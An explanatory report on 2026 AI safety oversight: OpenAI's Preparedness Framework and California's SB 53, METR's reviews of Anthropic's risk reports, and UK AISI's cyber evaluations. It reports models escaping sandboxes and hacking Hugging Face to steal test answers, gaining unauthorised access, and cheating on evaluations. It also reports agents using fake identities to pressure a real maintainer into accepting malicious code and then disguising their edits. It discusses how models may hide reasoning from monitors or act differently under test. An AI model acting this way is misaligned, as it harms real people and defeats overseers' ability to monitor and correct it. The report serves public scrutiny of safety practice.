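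The Midas Project made a similar point, noting that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI took precautions because it could not rule out dangerous hacking ability, yet it assumed the model was below the autonomy threshold even though it could not measure autonomy properly. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, even its own reading of the framework would have required the misalignment safeguards.

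### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires large AI companies to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, which it defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance and sets separate disclosure rules. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, and Nolan wrote that the total could run into millions, depending on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

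The law lets the company decide what its framework contains. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because OpenAI only had to pick a plan, be honest about it, and change it when necessary. OpenAI could have amended the table before deploying the model, but instead it explained what it had meant in a note on the day of the release.

The legal case has a weakness unrelated to autonomy, because OpenAI has two frameworks. In its undated *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI designates that document, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as the one it publishes to comply with California's SB 53. The document promises "appropriate" safety measures but has no rule that High cyber capability triggers safeguards against misalignment. If it was already in force in February, OpenAI could argue that breaking the Preparedness Framework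 would not violate SB 53.

The Midas Project could reply that OpenAI says the two documents "together" describe its practices. Other people have also been confused about the legal status of the Preparedness Framework. Nolan described its commitments as legally binding in February and as voluntary in July.

The ban on misleading statements could apply whichever document counts. A reader of the card's introduction would probably conclude that OpenAI had activated every safeguard that goes with a High rating. But OpenAI disclosed the gap and its interpretation of the rule later in the card, so it would be hard to show that the card as a whole was misleading.

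### After the complaint

In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

The dispute resumed in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, from a generation of models that OpenAI was also treating as High in cybersecurity, and the other was a more capable unreleased system. The models reportedly worked on their own for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Johnston argued that OpenAI could no longer rely on its February defence. In his view, the hack had plainly demonstrated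 long-range autonomy, and the remaining question was "where are the safeguards now".

The incident shows that the risk OpenAI had described in the framework, of a model getting past a sandbox and acting without direction, was real within six months. It doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, because the models involved were newer. That month OpenAI also wrote that a different internal model, designed to work for very long periods, had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI noticed because it was monitoring the model, and paused access while it wrote new tests. The existing tests' failure to catch this behavior is a good reason to doubt that the proxy tests in February could have settled whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

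Johnston and Calvin also thought the Hugging Face attack might put OpenAI's models at the Critical level, where the framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The wording was again a problem, because one route to Critical requires a model to find exploits "of all severity levels", and Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used in the attack might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. In August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models while it strengthened its research environments.

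OpenAI had promised in February to clarify the disputed clause in a future version of the framework. Six months later it was still preparing that version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By then the company was tightening sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems. The framework lists such protections against a misaligned model, but OpenAI strengthened them after the hack, not after the complaint. The same month, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

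California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in state court in San Francisco. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. This accusation resembles the Midas Project's complaint, but Bonta presented the suit as a response to cybersecurity incidents, so the court may never have to decide what the table required in February.

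## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex could not work alone for long periods, but outsiders never saw its reasoning. Anthropic made comparable claims about its models and let the nonprofit METR read its reasoning and publish a critique. METR reviewed five of these arguments between October 2025 and November 2026. It agreed each time that the risk was low, though often not for the reasons Anthropic gave.

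In May 2025, Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections. An error there would at worst have led to too much caution. METR reviewed more reassuring claims, in which Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to sabotage their users' work and could not yet take over AI research. If either claim was wrong, Anthropic would have too few protections in place.

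### How a review works

Anthropic writes an argument that some risk is low and gives METR the full text, including passages it plans to withhold from the public. It usually includes some internal evidence as well. METR sends questions, and Anthropic answers them in writing or on calls. METR then picks out the main claims. For each one, it judges whether Anthropic has given enough information and whether the reasoning is sound, and decides whether it agrees.

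METR also grades the problems it finds. A minor issue is very unlikely to affect the main conclusion. A significant issue creates real doubt about a claim but does not change the main conclusion. A critical issue would probably overturn that conclusion.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes a separate assessment of the redactions. METR looked at how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were fair, and whether it had balanced its own interests against the public's. METR also checked whether any redacted passage mattered to its disagreements with Anthropic. This check is probably the most useful to readers who have only the public version, because it shows whether they are missing part of the argument.

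METR works under a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reads each review before publication and can remove confidential information. Anthropic could also veto publication of some of the reviews. METR wrote in May 2026 that it wanted to end this general veto. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that the May review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if it never appeared.

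METR has cautioned that reviewing a developer's case is different from building an independent one. A reviewer who starts with the developer's list of dangers may miss a danger that the developer never considered.

### The pilot review, October 2025

Anthropic published its first report on sabotage, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on 28 October 2025, five months after it released Opus 4. The report describes itself as practice for duties the company's policy might later impose. The policy required a written case about such risks at its AI R&D-4 threshold.

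The report considers nine ways a model could set up a later catastrophe, such as doing safety research badly on purpose, planting flaws in code, or corrupting the training data of future models. Anthropic argued against all nine on the grounds that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

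METR began its review on 20 August. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, a critique by an internal team, sample data from its tests of Opus 4's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that the model was below its autonomy threshold. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had advised against releasing an early snapshot of the model.

METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability, and that METR had enough access to get roughly the same performance from the model as Anthropic's staff could. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish its answers. METR planned to check them by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it managed to interview only one, whose account matched Anthropic's answers fairly well.

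METR's most useful result came from a question about training. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic monitors this text for signs of bad intentions. If a company penalises a model in training for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic's own reviewers had apparently missed the mistake, and an outside reader of the first version could not have caught it.

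An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version lists nine minor and three significant ones, after Anthropic fixed many of the problems. The fixes improved Anthropic's report, but they also meant that the public saw an argument METR had already helped to correct.

Two of the three remaining significant issues were about what a model might do without reasoning about it in writing. METR thought Opus 4 could have learned to act almost instinctively on bad goals, or to recognise in the same way that it was being tested. If so, monitoring its written reasoning would miss the problem, and good behaviour in tests would be less reassuring. The third issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning its training data.

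METR still agreed that the risk was low. It thought that hidden misalignment was unlikely, given its experience with earlier models, and that Opus 4 was not capable enough for such misalignment to matter much. It also found the redactions fair, though two of them hid information that mattered to its conclusions, namely how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differed from it. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers what kind of information it had shared with METR. METR could not directly verify the computation figures.

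### Opus 4.6 and sabotage, March 2026

Anthropic wrote another sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR published its review on 12 March 2026. METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and a draft of the internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe caused by the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but it was less satisfied with the argument than it had been in October. It found weak reasoning in several places. It objected mainly to the tests of whether the model had bad intentions, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

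By the time METR finished its review, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident without this record, which Anthropic did not have when it decided to release the model.

The record later turned out to be incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January, during a hacking test that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. The incident doesn't contradict what METR wrote, because it did not happen in public use. But Anthropic did not find it for seven months, which is a good reason to put less weight on an absence of known incidents.

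The way Anthropic found the fourth incident also suggests that outside review is useful. The company had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and reported three similar incidents in July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that the search had missed a set of tests with internet access, which included the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

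### The new policy and its risk reports

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The thresholds became mainly recommendations for the industry, and the company began to argue its own case in periodic risk reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle. The later *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic who objected that the company had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally, and reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary.

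The change makes a reviewer's job harder because outsiders can hold a company to a definite threshold, whereas people can reasonably disagree about what counts as "very low risk." It also makes the job easier because Anthropic now has to write out a whole argument, while a threshold determination could be a few lines in a system card.

The argument also broadened. The old threshold for AI research was whether a model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher. In its first risk report, from February, Anthropic considered whether a model could fully automate research and development in any key field, and used AI research as an early proxy for the rest. By the time it published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, Anthropic had changed this threshold again, along with the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons and its rules on redactions and review. Anyone comparing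 the two reports therefore has to check whether Anthropic was still measuring its models against the same thresholds.

### The staff survey, May 2026

METR was harshest about the February report's section on automated research. In that section, Anthropic argued that neither Opus 4.6 nor any less capable Anthropic model was likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The concern is that a model that could do AI research by itself might speed up progress so much that people could not keep up with the dangers.

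Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests for automated R&D, so those tests could no longer measure how capable it was. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it.

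Anthropic had first reported this survey in the Opus 4.6 system card. The survey's title shows that it was about the old policy's ASL-4 level for AI research. Anthropic then reused it to support the broader claim in the risk report.

The biggest problem was that the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 45%. Even if all 16 people had chosen that answer straight away, Anthropic would have learned only that they thought the chance was below 50%, which is far from showing that the risk of a catastrophe is very low.

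Five of the 16 survey participants initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five by direct message and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR saw no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but it had only seen summaries of the conversations. It pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. Because Anthropic followed up only with those five, it could correct misunderstandings that had made answers more worrying, but not any that might have made the other 11 answers more reassuring.

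METR then found that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short. Anthropic thought this person was "clearly answering something different" and counted the response as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one did not answer directly.

The survey's wording may have pushed people in the same direction. The survey opened with a statement that it was one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR's own trials with software developers had also made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work. It especially doubted that staff could estimate the limits of a model they had not used for long.

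METR classed the small sample as a minor issue, which seems right. A survey that offered 160 people the same answer choices would have had most of the same problems.

METR also objected to Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had reasoned that if a model could not fully automate AI research, the risk was low for now. METR pointed out that research could move dangerously fast without full automation, for example if models wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would become automated before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought this was likely but wanted to see an argument for it.

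METR's verdicts on the main claims, in the version of the review that assumes Anthropic would correct its account of the survey, were:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
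| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| The same would be true if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its reports will need to be more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |

METR accepted the first and third claims but was not sure that the first supported the third. In the summary of its original review, METR wrote that on Anthropic's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because it had tested the model itself and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research.

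Anthropic had also sent METR extra material, including examples of the model's mistakes and the model's results on an index that combines many benchmarks. This material made METR somewhat less worried, but not enough to accept the conclusion without the outside evidence.

So METR was probably right that the model was safe in this respect, but its agreement does little to justify Anthropic's decision in February, which the company had to make before anyone could look back on months of public use. The same will be true of every new model, and later models are more likely to cross the threshold. When METR published its review on 8 May, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

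The direct effect on the report was small. METR shared both versions of its review with Anthropic on 27 April, one covering the report as it stood and one allowing for expected changes. The second version dropped one significant issue and one minor one, because METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one survey respondent had never directly answered. Four significant issues remained, and correcting a sentence about the survey could not fix any of them.

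METR also recommended that Anthropic word its surveys neutrally and include an answer such as "less than 1% chance". It further recommended that Anthropic track earlier signs of acceleration, such as the efficiency of its algorithms or its spending on research. In August, Anthropic discussed how much AI was speeding up its work, not only whether AI could replace its researchers. This was much closer to what METR had asked for, though the company may already have been moving in that direction.

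### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

The second risk report was 186 pages long and covered February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but was less confident in it because its best tests were saturated. It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed only the sections on misalignment and automated research, so its agreement does not extend to the weapons section.

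METR published the misalignment review on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call the review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, but it made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions during its checks.

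They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their reasons matter more than the agreement, because Anthropic's case had three main supports:

- Its models were unlikely to be able to do much harm in secret.
- They were unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways the company had not noticed.
- If a model did try to cause harm, Anthropic's safeguards would probably stop it.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied mainly on their judgment that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less trust in Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

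An argument based on models' limited abilities gets weaker with every new model. If Anthropic had shown that its training made models trustworthy, or that its safeguards could contain them, the conclusion might have applied to the next release too. But METR's agreement applied to the models Anthropic had in July, and how long it stayed useful depended on how quickly Anthropic's models improved.

METR was studying that question at the same time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR still did not have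 unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR published two documents on 5 November, the broader of which was its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3.

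| Measure of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, across other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The last figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, as Bot Mutiny explains. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

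Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by saying that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks, as METR did. METR's finding is narrower because much real research is not well specified.

The companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came closest of the five to disputing a threshold determination. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

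METR and Anthropic disagreed about how to describe Anthropic's speed-up from AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

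Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since the company believed its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the statement left out the doubt about that estimate, which readers needed to know about when the threshold was this close. The doubt also mattered in practice, because Anthropic's commitment to seek outside review covers only models past its threshold for automated AI research.

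Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further and concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Cotra was writing about November and METR's review was about July, so both could be right. Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they were trying to confirm an existing view.

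Anthropic made no redactions to the lightweight October review. For the November assessment, it gave METR deeper access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and, where it could, listed the kinds of evidence that were missing. The public cannot examine the redacted evidence, and even the people who saw it were unsure how to interpret it.

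### Assessments from inside the companies

All five reviews began with something Anthropic had written. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR made its own assessment of AI agents at several companies rather than judging one company's argument about one model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered the agents they were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. It focused on the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission.

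This approach covers the time when companies are using a new model internally before release, which release reviews easily miss. A model that sabotages research or copies itself could do so during that time. METR had argued since January 2025 that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage AI risk, according to the list in METR's *Updates*. Including four companies also reduces the dependence on any one developer's account of the dangers. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions. The exercise was still a voluntary pilot covering one month.

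In September 2026, Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement in which every leading AI company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compared this to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to it regardless of what other companies did.

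Anthropic began giving METR this access in October. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of the evidence behind its safety decisions would help criminals or competitors if published, so it wanted evaluators to study the evidence and publish their reasoning. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that METR's six-person team had access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of the team's risk analysis. That removes one of the main weaknesses of the earlier reviews, although the company can still make redactions.

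Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the offer. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements did not give them the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI said it was meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies had pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thought it might well be, but considered the Accord pledge weaker than Altman's promise.

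Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR on those grounds. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff for the job, and objected that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time.

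The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic can dismiss METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. The record on independence is mixed. METR has accepted Anthropic's conclusion all five times, but it has also published criticisms, including that the company's main evidence on automated research was inadequate. The staffing problem may ease, since METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

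Embedding evaluators also provides less assurance than the most demanding audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues, which would rule out serious deception by the company. In its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR did not come close to ruling this out, because it worked largely from data and interviews that Anthropic provided.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) doubts that evaluators are ready to verify or audit anything in this area. Cotra points out that companies do not make standard safety claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there is no agreed method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Evaluators of AI risk have to rely largely on judgement because they lack the settled rules that financial auditors can apply. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that other researchers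 can debate it and work out what the rules should be. Six weeks after the essay appeared, METR published its assessment of Anthropic without most of the evidence it had found most informative.

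## UK AISI's published tests of cyber-capable models, 2026

In 2026, UK AISI published its own scores for how well leading models could break into simulated computer networks, along with the number of attempts and the main weaknesses of its tests. In its spring reports, it did not place any model above or below a company's threshold. METR, by contrast, published its conclusions about Anthropic's models but could not share most of the evidence for them.

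UK AISI's published tests in 2026 gave the public more information than it had in 2025, when details of the institute's work on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent came mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers could now compare a government's figures with a company's claims.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

UK AISI tests hacking ability mainly with capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines, where the model has to link dozens of steps.

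Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published that month, reports that the model succeeded at expert-level capture-the-flag challenges 73% of the time. No model could complete challenges at that level before April 2025.

The institute then had two ranges. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Cooling Tower involves operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

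| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not solved; 16 of 32 steps on average | Not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not given |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three successes to six might be luck. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved, because no model had solved that range before. UK AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change the institute's estimates. Companies face the same problem when they use an early version to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

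The ranges were easier to attack than real networks. The model started with access to a small, weakly defended network with no defenders or defensive software, and it was not penalized for setting off alerts. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended company systems on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The token budget, however, probably made the model look weaker than it was. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker willing to spend more might have done better.

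UK AISI's shorter tests were becoming too easy to measure the newest models. The institute uses them to estimate the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did better than either trend predicted, but the institute couldn't tell by how much because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five, with one-fortieth of the budget used for the ranges. Like Anthropic's quick biology tests, the shorter tests could no longer show that a model was below a threshold.

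UK AISI's spring results partly support each company's claims. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative costing more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, and some pointed out that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks. UK AISI's tests showed that Mythos Preview was a real advance over earlier models, and that by May GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's first score on The Last Ones. The tests could not show whether Mythos Preview was as dangerous as Anthropic believed, because neither cyber range had defenders.

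OpenAI wrote in August that it had rated its previous models High for cybersecurity. In the institute's test, GPT-5.5 automated an attack on a weakly defended network. That result is consistent with OpenAI's rating, but the High threshold refers to better-defended targets.

### Models under test acted against real people

In late July, UK AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, one new and one existing, to compare the ranges. In 10 of the 122 runs, models took actions on the live internet that went beyond their task and targeted real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July.

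| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 did this in about a fifth of its runs, but that figure is a poor guide to how often it would happen elsewhere because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found the messages and followed the instructions.

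In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases agents came close to succeeding and their failure depended on human vigilance.

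The institute had chosen two of the settings that made this possible. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Evaluators commonly did both. Because the agents already had internet access, none of them had to break out of its test environment, unlike OpenAI's models, which had broken out of theirs before attacking Hugging Face that month.

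Mistakes and omissions also contributed. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going outside its assigned scope. The institute had not told the agents to stay away from real people, thinking this unnecessary, and nobody was watching the runs live. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, the security team noticed unusual data leaving the system and contained the incident within about an hour.

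The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain this behaviour, because some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. UK AISI reported mixed evidence on how far the agents understood that the people were real, and later published a separate analysis of why Mythos 5 acted as it did. It also said it would work with METR on an independent review of the incident, although they had not yet settled its scope.

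UK AISI had some warning, having reported on 21 July that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats on a simulated task is already trying methods its operators didn't intend, and open internet access gave these agents many more to try.

Some of the risk was necessary, because testers who leave the classifiers on learn less about what a model could do for someone who got past them. But the faulty prompt made the test more dangerous and less informative. Open internet access was also avoidable, at least in this form, because the institute already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It admitted that it had not revisited its judgement about this risk quickly enough as models improved. The people who faced the consequences, including the maintainer, had not agreed to take part.

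### The pause and the changes of 1 October

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, in UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had made the changes it had promised and could resume most of its evaluation work:

- It tightened its controls on internet access. Staff now have to justify granting access, which used to be the default in these tests.
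- It introduced monitoring that follows an evaluation as it runs, designed to flag or block actions outside the task.
- It reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. It had promised extra checks that a model can solve each task by the intended route.

The institute called this the first phase of the work. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped with it.

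During the pause, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical and, in early September, released it as GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI, the government body best placed to check the decision, was still rebuilding its most realistic tests.

Before Astra's release, the institute tested it for the kind of behaviour seen in July. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, describes the tests. This time other AI models simulated the whole scenario, so Astra could not reach anything real. The cyber classifiers were off, and the instructions asked Astra only to complete a cyber evaluation. It attempted unsanctioned attacks on simulated open-source projects in 29.2% of the simulations, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. This rate was higher than that of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

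The result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of Astra on 1 September as its "most aligned model to date". OpenAI had built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, using very hard tasks on which a model might attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra never did, but in the institute's test Astra behaved worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

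Both results could be right, because the tests tempted Astra in different ways. Astra might avoid the kind of misconduct OpenAI had looked for and still engage in another kind. On 9 September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how its test related to the model's training, and added a caveat that the institute's finding supports: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

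The institute's test also bears on OpenAI's decision to release Astra. OpenAI had identified two dangers from a model with Critical cyber capabilities: someone could misuse it, or it could take unauthorised actions by itself. OpenAI relied partly on Astra's good behaviour to address the second danger, and the test gave readers a reason to trust that behaviour less. But because the classifiers were off, the test could not show whether OpenAI's other protections would have stopped the attacks.

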